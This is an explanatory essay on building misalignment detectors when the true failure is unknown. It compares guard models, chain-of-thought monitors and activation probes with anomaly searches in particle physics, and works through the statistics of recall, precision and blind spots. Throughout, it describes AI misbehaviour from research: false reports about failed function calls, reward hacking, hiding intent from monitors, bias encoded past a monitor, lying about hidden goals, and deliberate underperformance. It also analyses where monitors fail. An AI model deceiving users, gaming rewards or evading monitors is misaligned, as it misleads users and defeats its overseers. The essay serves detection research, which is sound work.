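# Training misalignment detectors when the true failure mode is unknown

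## The problem of detecting a failure nobody has seen

A misalignment detector scores an AI model's behaviour and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers or users intend, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task. Developers train these detectors on examples of bad behaviour, so a detector learns the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include, but the failure that ends up mattering may be of a different kind. Particle physicists have faced a similar problem for decades, because they search collision data for new particles without knowing which theory, if any, describes those particles correctly. Some of their methods may carry over to AI.

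### A false report that scored as safe

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. An AI assistant calls a function, a small program that acts on the user's behalf, to add "buy groceries" to the user's to-do list. The function returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the task is on the list with a due date.

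A guard model, meaning a language model fine-tuned to sort conversations into safe and unsafe, scores this exchange as safe. In its training data, function calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe", and Feng and colleagues think the guard model extended that pattern to a call that failed. With a threshold that let through 99% of ordinary conversations, the guard model flagged 90.8% of harmful chats of the kind it was trained on, but only 0.6% (about nine) of 1,458 conversations in which an assistant misled the user about missing or failed functions.

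The researchers already knew about this failure and deliberately kept it out of the training set, because nobody can collect examples of a failure that is really unknown. Finding a failure that is new to commercial guard models would also be a research project of its own, because those models have already trained on so much safety data. The held-out failure is now an ordinary research target. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, has separate detection targets for reports that falsify, conceal or equivocate. Developers can train against a failure once somebody has described it, so the concern is the failures that nobody has described yet.

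### What a detector reads

The guard model reads the transcript of messages, function calls and their results. Other detectors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI used GPT-4o with a simple prompt to read the chain of thought of a more capable model during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o flagged reward hacking, which means using tricks that earn the reward without doing the task. OpenAI warned that this evidence is fragile, because if developers train hard against what the chain of thought reveals, the model can learn to keep its intent out of the text and go on misbehaving.

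A detector can also use the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes each word, instead of its text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that, in its simplest form, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two specially trained models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them is lying. With the reasoning text removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so the words alone don't reveal which model is lying. A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

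### Recall, false alarms and precision

Those two percentages are the basic measures of any detector. Recall, which physicists call signal efficiency, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Feng and colleagues therefore choose the threshold $t$ so that only 1% of safe, familiar conversations score above it, then measure recall at that threshold for each kind of misaligned conversation.

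Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it depends on something the other two measures leave out, namely how rare the real cases are. Suppose a developer runs the guard model on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful in a familiar way:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 98,910 | 100,000 |

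Recall is 91 out of 100, and the false-positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is 91 out of 1,090, or about 8%, so a reviewer of the flagged conversations will find about eleven false alarms for every real case. If the 100 misaligned conversations were instead false reports about functions, the same detector at the same threshold would still raise 999 false alarms but catch only about one case, and precision would drop to roughly 0.1%. Recall is specific to the kind of failure it was measured on, so the 91% can't be assumed to hold for other kinds.

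A developer can check precision in a live system by reading what the detector flags, but recall is much harder to check. *Misalignment classifiers*, a 2025 essay from members of the UK AI Security Institute's control team, describes a detector that flags one transcript in a thousand. Developers can't read all of the other 99.9%, and if misalignment is rare, even a large random sample of them will contain very few cases. So developers estimate recall on examples they have gathered or made, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those examples resemble real misalignment.

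Many papers report a single number called AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random real case above a random ordinary one. If two misaligned transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The misaligned transcript scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient but also makes it easy to read too much into. If a detector scores 2% of ordinary cases above every real case and the rest below, its AUROC is 0.98, but its recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is zero.

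The last term, out of distribution, means unlike the data a detector was trained on, so it is always relative to a particular training set. The very broad data originally used to train the guard model's underlying language model probably included plenty about errors and lies. But Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour to call unsafe from its later and much narrower safety training, and false reports about functions were out of distribution for that training.

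### Why the training examples are hypotheses

The natural place to look for examples is the record of what deployed models have done. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent incidents in which AI agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. But these incidents are too few to form a training set, and routine monitoring has added little of the most serious kind. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported on a monitor that OpenAI ran for five months over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions. No real conversation triggered the top severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported,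 which gives some reassurance about its recall, but only for behaviour that employees could notice. The lack of top-level alerts could mean that no such behaviour occurred or that the monitor missed it.

Even a few confirmed cases of misalignment would help in training a detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, plan for a future with abundant aligned behaviour and perhaps one to three verified instances of misalignment. In their tests on spam and honesty detection, probes generally did better when trained on a few positives and many negatives than on equal numbers of both. This approach needs at least one confirmed case, so it doesn't help with a failure that nobody has seen yet.

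So researchers make the examples themselves. A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately train or prompt to show a particular kind of misalignment so that they can study it, much as biologists study disease in laboratory mice. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, argued for this approach and reported that there was then almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, in which a model tricks its overseers. It proposed starting with heavy help, such as telling the model to behave well in training and badly afterwards, and then gradually removing that help. An organism made with heavy help shows only that a behaviour is possible, but one that develops the behaviour despite training designed to prevent it also gives some evidence of how likely the behaviour is.

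Model organisms also have a practical advantage, because the researcher knows what was built into them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. But people build organisms for different purposes. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst cases, such as models that hide an ability behind a password; natural ones, where a realistic change to training produces the bad behaviour; and constructed ones, where researchers directly try to build the kind of AI they fear. An organism that is good for stress-testing a safety measure may not resemble anything that would arise naturally.

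The training set of Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, labelled by whether they contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. Models rarely deceive unprompted, so the researchers had them play deception games, instructed or pressured them to lie, or let them continue a long conversation in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. Most of the other transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The researchers believe the collection is the largest and most varied of its kind, but they also call it largely artificial.

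Each such family is a hypothesised failure, a kind of misbehaviour that developers have thought of and can produce examples of. The true failure is whatever occurs, and it may match none of them. The labels on those examples are also open to doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently call strategic deception rather than, say, a model role-playing a liar because the prompt led it to. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) lists earlier probes with AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999, but those scores are for failures that researchers had defined in advance.

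### The same problem at a particle collider

At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons meet 40 million times a second. Instruments record the particles that fly out, with their energies and angles. Physicists call each recorded collision an event. The Standard Model, the current theory of the known particles and forces, describes ordinary events well. But *Mixture–of–theories Training* (Caron, Ruiz de Austri and Zhang, 2022) notes that the theory does not explain dark matter or the masses of neutrinos, or describe gravity where quantum effects matter. Physicists therefore expect to find something more, but only rarely. *ML-based Model Agnostic Searches in Particle Physics* (Amram, 2026) estimates that fewer than one in a billion collisions would produce new particles.

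The rare events being sought are the signal, and the ordinary ones among which they lie are the background. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, write the data as a mixture of the two:

$$p_{\text{data}}(z) = (1-\lambda)\,p_b(z) + \lambda\,p_s(z)$$

Here $z$ is whatever the instruments measure in one event, $p_b$ and $p_s$ are the probability distributions of background and signal, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of events that are signal, which may be zero. Physicists can get samples from $p_b$ by simulation or from regions of the data where they expect no signal, but they do not know $p_s$ or $\lambda$.

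The traditional solution is to take $p_s$ from a theory. After someone proposes a new particle, physicists use software to simulate the collisions that would produce it, its decay and the traces it would leave in the instruments. They label the simulated signal events 1 and the Standard Model (background) events 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier in effect learns the likelihood ratio, which is an event's probability under the signal divided by its probability under the background. Physicists then apply the classifier to real data and check whether more events score highly than the Standard Model predicts. Caron and colleagues cite the top quark and the Higgs boson as discoveries where this kind of approach worked, because physicists knew what signal to look for.

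The collider has found no new elementary particle since the Higgs in 2012. Amram counts roughly 1,000 searches, each taking about three person-years of work, and asks, "What if we aren't looking in the right places?" Physicists have proposed a great many theories, none of them confirmed, and most have free parameters, such as the new particle's mass, that change what the signal would look like. Tuning a search to one possible signal can make it worse at finding others. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports an example from CMS, one of the collider's large experiments, involving jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. A jet's energy can gather into two or more separate prongs. A selection tuned to two-prong jets improved the search for a two-prong signal, but for a three-prong signal it was much worse than making no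 selection at all. The reverse held for a selection tuned to three prongs. Something very similar happened to the guard model.

### How the two fields line up

A proposed physics theory corresponds to a hypothesised failure. The simulation that generates events from the theory corresponds to the model organism, which generates transcripts and activations from the hypothesised failure. Standard Model events correspond to benign transcripts, and any new particle that actually exists corresponds to the true failure.

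The comparison with particle physics still needs to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it. Physicists calculate their background from a theory, but no theory predicts what ordinary users and assistants will write to each other next month. A capable AI model, unlike a proton, might also behave differently when somebody is watching.

If the comparison with particle physics holds well enough, it offers three strategies for detecting a signal that nobody can specify. A mixed detector learns to separate ordinary cases from a pool of many hypothesised failures, as Caron and colleagues did with many theories at once. A parameterised detector takes a description of the hypothesis as an extra input, so that one network can look for a light particle or a heavy one, or for different suspected kinds of misbehaviour. A signal-agnostic search uses no examples of the signal and looks instead for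 unusual single cases or for differences between whole populations. It is less sensitive than a search designed for a particular signal, so that signal has to be stronger to show up.

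## What is lost when the signal is not specified

Statistical theory can quantify how much sensitivity a search loses when the signal is not specified, starting from the easiest case, where the signal's exact form is known.

### The best score for one known signal

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, explained that a test can reject the ordinary explanation when it is true (a false alarm) or accept it when it is false (a miss). They compared this to a court that may convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one, and left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They also doubted that a test could show whether any one hypothesis was true. It could only supply a rule that would not be wrong too often over many cases. A developer who runs a detector on thousands of transcripts a day wants roughly that kind of rule.

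Their main result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best rule when the distributions of background and signal, $p_b$ and $p_s$, are both fully known. Among all detectors with a given false-positive rate, the one with the highest recall flags a case $z$ when the likelihood ratio

$$L(z) = \frac{p_s(z)}{p_b(z)}$$

is above some threshold $k$. The allowed false-positive rate determines $k$.

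A detector with a limited false-positive rate should first flag the phrases with the highest ratio of frequency in false reports to frequency in ordinary transcripts. Suppose one phrase appears in 30% of false reports and 0.1% of ordinary transcripts, a ratio of 300. A second phrase appears in 60% of false reports and 5% of ordinary transcripts, a ratio of 12, and no transcript contains both. If the limit is 1%, the detector should flag every transcript with the first phrase, which uses only 0.1 percentage points. The other 0.9 points are enough to flag a random 18% of the transcripts with the second phrase. Recall is then 30% plus 18% of 60%, or about 41%. If the detector used the whole 1% on the second phrase, recall would be only 12%, even though that phrase is more common in false reports.

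The proof takes a few lines, and the University of Washington's *Testing*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives it in this form. Let $\phi(z)$ be 1 where the likelihood-ratio detector flags and 0 where it doesn't, and let $\phi^*$ be any rival whose false-positive rate is no higher. Then

$$\int (\phi - \phi^*)(p_s - k\,p_b)\,dz \ge 0.$$

Where $p_s$ is larger than $k\,p_b$, $\phi$ is 1, so the first bracket can't be negative. Where $p_s$ is smaller, $\phi$ is 0, so the first bracket can't be positive. The product is therefore never negative. Rearranging shows that the recall of $\phi$ exceeds that of $\phi^*$ by at least $k$ times the difference in their false-positive rates, and that difference is zero or more.

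Any score that ranks cases in the same order as the ratio gives the same recall, so a classifier doesn't have to output the ratio itself. Finding the right score also doesn't require knowing how rare the signal is. Amram and colleagues point out that the ratio between the real data, a mixture with a fraction $\lambda$ of signal, and pure background is $(1-\lambda) + \lambda L(z)$, which ranks single cases in the same order as $L(z)$. Rarity does matter for where to set the threshold. The lemma is also why Amram treats a supervised classifier trained on exactly the right signal as the upper limit for any other method. He adds that anomaly searches often fall well short of this limit.

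### When the signal could take many forms

The lemma applies to tests between two fully specified distributions. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it fully specifies the distribution and composite if it leaves something open. "The model is lying about a failed function call in the way our model organism does" might be close to simple, but "The model is misaligned somehow" is composite and leaves almost everything about the distribution open.

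Some composite hypotheses can be tested without losing detection power. Suppose the measurements are normally distributed and the signal always raises one of them by an unknown amount. The best detectors for small and large increases use the same threshold on that measurement, so one detector is best for increases of any size. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. Similarly, an AI developer who knows what kind of failure to expect, but not how blatant it will be, may lose no detection power.

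But this depends on the shape of the noise. The University of Washington notes give a counterexample with the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails. The best test for tiny shifts scores a measurement $x$ by $2x/(1+x^2)$, which peaks at $x = 1$ and then falls towards zero. With one measurement, it would flag a value of 1 but not 100. As the shift grows, the test's recall goes to zero.

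When the signal is not specified, there is usually no single test that is best for every possible signal. The converse of the Neyman-Pearson lemma is that any best test for a given signal must be that signal's likelihood-ratio test, except in how it handles ties. If the likelihood ratios for two possible signals rank the cases differently, no test can be best for both. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University say that optimality theory usually fails to produce a best test for composite hypotheses, and that statisticians look for reasonable heuristics instead.

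One option is to average. The developer gives each hypothesis $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the score

$$\sum_i w_i \frac{p_i(z)}{p_b(z)}.$$

This is the likelihood ratio for a signal drawn at random from the hypotheses, so the lemma applies again, and no other detector has higher average recall under those weights. *ECE531 Lecture 4b* (Brown, 2011) gives a more general Bayesian version that weights each hypothesis by both its probability and how bad it would be to get it wrong. A developer could use this version to give more weight to a failure that is unlikely but very harmful.

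Another option is to score the case by the largest of the ratios $p_i(z)/p_b(z)$, which is the ratio for the hypothesis that fits the case best. This method needs no weights. Neyman and Pearson had proposed a version of it in earlier papers on intuitive grounds, and found that it reproduced many tests already in use. It is not guaranteed to be the best test in general, but Amram and colleagues report that tests of this type usually have good sensitivity in practice.

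The last option is to drop the list of hypotheses and test for any departure from the background. The classic example is the chi-square test, which measures how far each observation is from its expected value in units of the usual spread, squares these distances, and adds them up.

### A worked example in 100 dimensions

A simple example shows how much these choices matter. Each transcript is represented by 100 numbers, which could be rescaled activations. For ordinary transcripts, these numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Misaligned transcripts follow the same distribution, shifted by a distance of 3 in a direction that depends on the kind of failure. Every detector is allowed to flag 1% of ordinary transcripts.

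If the developer knows the direction $u$, the likelihood ratio is $\exp(3\,u\cdot z - 4.5)$, where $u\cdot z$ is the transcript's position along that direction. The detector therefore only has to compute $u\cdot z$, which is what a linear probe does. A threshold of 2.33 on $u\cdot z$ flags 1% of ordinary transcripts. Misaligned transcripts are centred on 3, and the same threshold flags 75% of them.

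If the developer aims the detector in the wrong direction, it measures only the part of the shift that lies along that direction, which is 3 times the cosine of the angle between the two. At 30 degrees off, that part is 2.6 and recall is still 61%. At 60 degrees, it is 1.5 and recall is 20%. At 90 degrees, the detector flags 1% of misaligned transcripts, the same rate as for ordinary ones. A random guess would usually do poorly, because two random directions in 100 dimensions are usually within about ten degrees of a right angle.

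Suppose instead that the developer has ten candidate directions at right angles to each other, and one of them is correct. The detector can score a transcript on all ten and flag it if any score is high enough, but each extra direction adds another chance of a false alarm. *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BUMPHUNTER* (Choudalakis, 2018) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as $1-(1-a)^N$, where each of $N$ independent tests has a false-positive rate $a$. To keep this chance at 1% with ten directions, $a$ has to be about 0.1%, which raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09. The true direction alone passes that threshold 46.5% of the time. Including transcripts flagged by chance on one of the other nine directions, recall is 47%. With a hundred directions, the threshold is 3.72 and recall is 24%.

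The chi-square test adds up the squares of all 100 numbers. For ordinary transcripts, the total averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, and exceeds 135.8 only 1% of the time. A shift of 3 in any direction raises the average by 9, which is less than the standard deviation, so recall is only 5%.

The table compares these detectors when the true failure lies along one of the ten candidate directions and when it lies along an eleventh, at right angles to all ten. The scan of a hundred also includes the eleventh.

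| Detector | Recall, failure along candidate 1 | Recall, failure along direction 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at candidate 1 | 75% | 1% |
| Scan of the ten candidates | 47% | 1% |
| Scan of 100 directions | 24% | 24% |
| Sum of the ten candidate scores | 8% | 1% |
| Chi-square test | 5% | 5% |

A list of ten hypotheses is very valuable if it includes the true failure, even if the other nine are wrong. But if the failure is orthogonal to everything on the list, the scan is no better than flagging transcripts at random. In that case the chi-square test does better than the scan, although it is still a poor detector.

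The fourth row shows what happens when a developer trains one linear classifier on a pool with equal numbers of examples from each of the ten candidates. Because the ten are interchangeable, the classifier weights them equally, and its score is the sum of the ten separate scores. That sum contains the noise from all ten directions but the shift from only one. After rescaling the noise to unit variance, the shift is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95, and recall drops to 8%.

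The problem here is the linear classifier. Averaging the hypotheses, as the lemma recommends, means averaging their likelihood ratios, which gives a score proportional to $e^{3z_1} + e^{3z_2} + \dots + e^{3z_{10}}$, where $z_1$ to $z_{10}$ are the positions along the ten directions. If $z_1$ is 3.5 and the rest are zero, the first term is about 36,000 and each of the others is 1. The largest term dominates, so the score behaves much like the scan. Its average recall over the ten directions must be at least the scan's 47%, because the lemma guarantees that no detector has a higher average. A classifier therefore needs to be able to learn a curved boundary to benefit from a mixture.

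No detector has higher recall than the chi-square test on average over all directions, so the 5% is not due to a poor choice of test. This follows from the lemma, because averaging the likelihood ratio over every possible direction with equal weight gives a result that depends only on the length of $z$ and ranks transcripts exactly as the chi-square test does. Using only the best-fitting direction, instead of averaging, also gives this ranking. *Towards a unified theory for testing statistical hypothesis* (2024) lists a similar optimality property for Hotelling's $T^2$ test, a relative of the chi-square test for when the spread of the background has to be estimated from data.

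The scan of a hundred directions is consistent with this. Its recall is 24% for a failure that lies exactly along one of those directions, but only about 3% for a failure that shifts all hundred numbers equally, by 0.3 each. Using the scan means assuming that failures will line up with the chosen directions, even though a hundred directions are enough to describe the whole space.

Real activations are not this tidy, and real failures may well share features that bring their directions closer together, which would help. Still, Choudalakis found a similar pattern in a more realistic physics problem. He simulated a smoothly falling spectrum and added a small bump at one of three positions. A test that knew the bump's position and shape detected it in 58%, 58% and 37% of the simulated datasets. A scan over positions and widths, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, detected it in 21%, 29% and 11%.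 In a separate comparison with the background fixed in advance, the scan was much more sensitive than a chi-square test at two of the positions, but not for the bump far out in the tail, where there was hardly any background.

### Every test has blind spots

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that the trouble is general. His result covers any test of whether something has shifted normally distributed data, however clever the test is. Take a set of directions at right angles to each other, and let $r_i$ be the test's recall for a shift of size $K$ along the $i$-th one. With a false-positive rate of $\alpha$,

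$$\sum_i (r_i - \alpha)^2 \le \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of directions, so it works like a fixed total of detection ability that a test can concentrate on a few directions or spread thinly over many.

For a shift of 2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the total is 0.53. A detector built for one known direction has 37% recall, 36 points above the false-positive rate, and accounts for 0.13 (0.36 squared) of the total. No test can reach 37% recall in more than four directions at once. A test with equal recall in every direction could reach at most about 8% across 100 directions and less than 2% across 10,000.

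The total rises steeply with the size of the shift. For a shift of 3, as in the worked example, it is about 80, of which 75% recall in all 100 directions would use only 55. So the averaging argument, not Janssen's inequality, explains the 5% in that example. The inequality becomes important when the signal is faint or the number of possible directions is very large.

Janssen concludes that every test favours a limited set of directions, whether or not anybody chose them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common general-purpose comparison of cumulative distributions, is most sensitive to shifts in the median. *Data-Driven Neyman's Tests* (Inglot and Ledwina, 1996) describes earlier work showing that this test and another standard one behave much like tests for a single direction. In directions they do not favour, their recall is close to the false-positive rate. Someone who picked such a test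 because it seemed to assume nothing would be relying on an unexamined assumption about which directions matter.

More measurements can also make an all-purpose test worse. Janssen (2003) shows in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* that the test with the best worst-case recall over $d$ dimensions needs a signal that grows as $d^{1/4}$. In the worked example, the chi-square test needs a shift of about 7 to reach the 75% recall that a correctly aimed detector gets with a shift of 3. With sixteen times as many dimensions, the chi-square test would need roughly double that shift. A developer who gives an all-purpose detector thousands of extra activations may weaken it, unless those activations carry some of the signal.

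Janssen advises finding out which directions a test favours and choosing them deliberately, using whatever is known about the problem. Amram and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for physics. They recommend building in physically motivated assumptions, so that a search is sensitive to plausible new particles and less sensitive to instrument faults. They also recommend running several searches with different blind spots.

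### Significance improvement

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a natural measure when a reviewer checks flagged cases one at a time. Physicists usually can't tell whether a single event is signal, so they check whether more events pass a selection than they would expect from background alone. If they expect $B$ background events, the count varies by about $\sqrt{B}$ by chance, so $S$ signal events stand out when $S/\sqrt{B}$ is large.

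A selection that keeps a fraction $\varepsilon_S$ of the signal and $\varepsilon_B$ of the background multiplies $S/\sqrt{B}$ by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}}.$$

*Multivariate discrimination and the Higgs+W/Z search* (Gallicchio, Huth and colleagues, 2010) uses a measure called the significance improvement characteristic. In detector terms, it is recall divided by the square root of the false-positive rate. A value of 1 means the selection is no better than keeping every event.

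Their example is a selection from an earlier proposal for finding the Higgs boson, which kept only events with a very energetic Z boson. It kept 1 in 20 signal events and 1 in 320 background events, so the ratio of signal to background rose by a factor of 16. But the statistical significance, measured by $S/\sqrt{B}$, fell, because it was multiplied by $\frac{1}{20} \div \sqrt{\frac{1}{320}}$, or 0.89. Their reference sample has 370 expected signal events and 33,700 background events, which gives an $S/\sqrt{B}$ of 2.0. The selection would leave about 18 signal events and 105 background events, lowering $S/\sqrt{B}$ to 1.8. The selection had other benefits because physicists used it with techniques that measured the Higgs mass more sharply, but judged by event counts alone, it discarded too much signal.

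The significance improvement is the recall divided by the square root of the false-positive rate, so at a rate of 1% it is ten times the recall. In the Gaussian example, that gives 7.5 for the correctly aimed detector, 4.7 for the scan of ten and 2.4 for the scan of a hundred. The chi-square test gets about 0.5, so anyone looking for an excess would do better with no selection at all. A much looser threshold raises the test's score to only just above 1. The guard model that missed false reports about functions would score 0.06 on those reports and about 9 on the harmful chats it was trained to catch.

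Gallicchio and colleagues note that significance improvement is the right measure when chance variation in the background is the main source of error. If the main source of error is the background estimate, the ratio $\varepsilon_S/\varepsilon_B$ matters more, because an error of a few percent in a large background can look like a signal no matter how much data there is. By that measure, the energetic-Z selection looks good again because it increases purity sixteenfold.

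## When a model organism can stand in for the real failure

The calculations above assume that the signal distribution under each hypothesis is known, which is nearly true in physics. Once a theory's free parameters are fixed, it implies how often each kind of collision should occur and what the instruments should record. A simulated event is a fair example of what the theory predicts, even if the theory is false. No comparable theory connects "the model deceives its overseers" to particular words or activations. A researcher has to choose a base model, a prompt or training set, and a training method, and the transcripts depend on all of these choices. Developers can therefore have the right hypothesis and still train a detector on examples that represent it poorly.

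Whether an organism is a good stand-in depends on whether it shows the behaviour, whether it does so for the reason that would make the behaviour dangerous, and whether its text and activations look like those of a model that had developed the failure on its own. Researchers nearly always check the behaviour and often stop there. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed eleven earlier works. All eleven measured how often the organism showed the target behaviour, but only one fully reported whether its written reasoning still looked natural, and only one did so for its activations.

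### The case for building organisms

A model that is very good at deceiving its developers will pass their tests. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* therefore proposes that developers start with deception they have built in or have set up a way to check.

In one proposed experiment, a prompt gives the model an odd goal, such as telling users that the AI hates them, and a tag marks each conversation as training or deployment. Researchers train the model to be helpful and harmless, then change the tag to deployment and see what it does. The model also gets a private scratchpad, which researchers remove before scoring its answers. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to make the scratchpad look harmless, so researchers can read it for the reasons behind the model's behaviour.

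The proposal also acknowledges a real risk that misalignment produced in a laboratory works differently from misalignment that arises by itself. A fix that works on a bad goal supplied in a prompt might do nothing for a bad goal acquired during the model's original training. To address this, the proposal suggests producing the same failure in many ways, for instance by training a prompted behaviour into the model's weights and then removing the prompt, and looking for explanations that hold across all the versions.

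The objection matters more for detectors than for demonstrations that a failure is possible, because a detector learns whatever separates the model organisms from ordinary models. That may include signs that researchers made them in a laboratory.

### Reflex, role-play or deception

Smith and colleagues argue that, for deception, researchers mostly can't yet tell whether a model organism misbehaves for the relevant reason. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Applying that definition requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and researchers often can't determine either from a transcript. They find that many existing examples have a simpler explanation.

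Some deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and would play differently if the opponent believed something else. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a reflex like the dog's, which doesn't depend on what Alice believes.

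Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the bias or picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

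Role-play is another possible explanation. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a thriller, describing its rigid posture and calm face before assuring the president that the documents were safe. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

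Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, gave an even odder result on an early version of another dataset. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter but followed it with an explanation that the error was deliberate, so the answer was unlikely to deceive the user.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Gemini went along with this, and they found it very hard to talk it out of the claim. That resistance disappeared when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, and it almost always dropped its MASK characters once they said the role-play was over. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its answers may have been honest rather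 than lies. This is a problem for a common way of labelling data, in which researchers ask a neutral question to find out what the model believes and then assume that it holds the same belief under pressure.

All three problems arise because it is hard to infer a language model's beliefs from its behaviour. People can infer an animal's beliefs from what it does because they have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and a chatbot takes few actions that could contradict its words. Agents that use tools may give clearer evidence, although their behaviour also has more possible explanations.

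Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuned organisms would avoid these problems, but they no longer think so. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's behavior, so it can train the model to make false statements without believing them. Researchers can also train the model on documents that treat an invented fact as true, hoping it will come to believe the fact. This works for some facts and fails for others, especially implausible ones, so they still have to test for the belief as they would in any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes that test harder. Beliefs with side effects are more promising. For example, a model that secretly takes the user to be a woman may reveal this by using feminine forms when it translates into French.

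Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently show that detectors trained on simple deception work on strategic deception. They don't claim that these detectors will fail. This seems a strong reason not to quote a recall figure for strategic deception, but a much weaker reason not to train on model organisms at all.

### Checking what an organism believes

More optimistic researchers often suggest detecting lies, meaning statements the model itself believes to be false, without trying to determine its motives. For many plain facts, they can measure belief fairly well by asking the model in different ways and checking whether it also acts on the answer. Smith and colleagues think this is useful but expect reflexes, role-play and shifting beliefs to complicate lie detection too. Anthropic notes that a lie detector scores only assertions, so it can miss a model that conceals a great deal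 without asserting anything false.

How much the labelling problem matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying. For that, the organism only has to do the harmful thing. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal", which requires organisms that believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them.

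They then built 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote a system prompt, collected the model's responses under that prompt, had another model edit the responses for consistency, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses without the prompt. One organism believes that the user is female. In its reasoning, it uses this belief to choose feminine endings for a French translation, but if the user asks, it denies knowing their gender.

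The training also shaped the written reasoning, so the reasoning could itself have become a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. *Did you lie?* reports that the gender organisms acted on the belief in 60–78% of these cases. An organism trained to do badly at maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

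This method is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build verified organisms whose lies are detectable in at least one setting, and the test set excludes lies that no method can expose.

Their results suggest that detector performance depends heavily on how researchers produce the lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught with the share of honest cases correctly left unflagged, so chance is 0.5. On prompted lies, the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought had medians between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained organisms, they fell to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the organisms chosen were ones whose reasoning revealed the lie.

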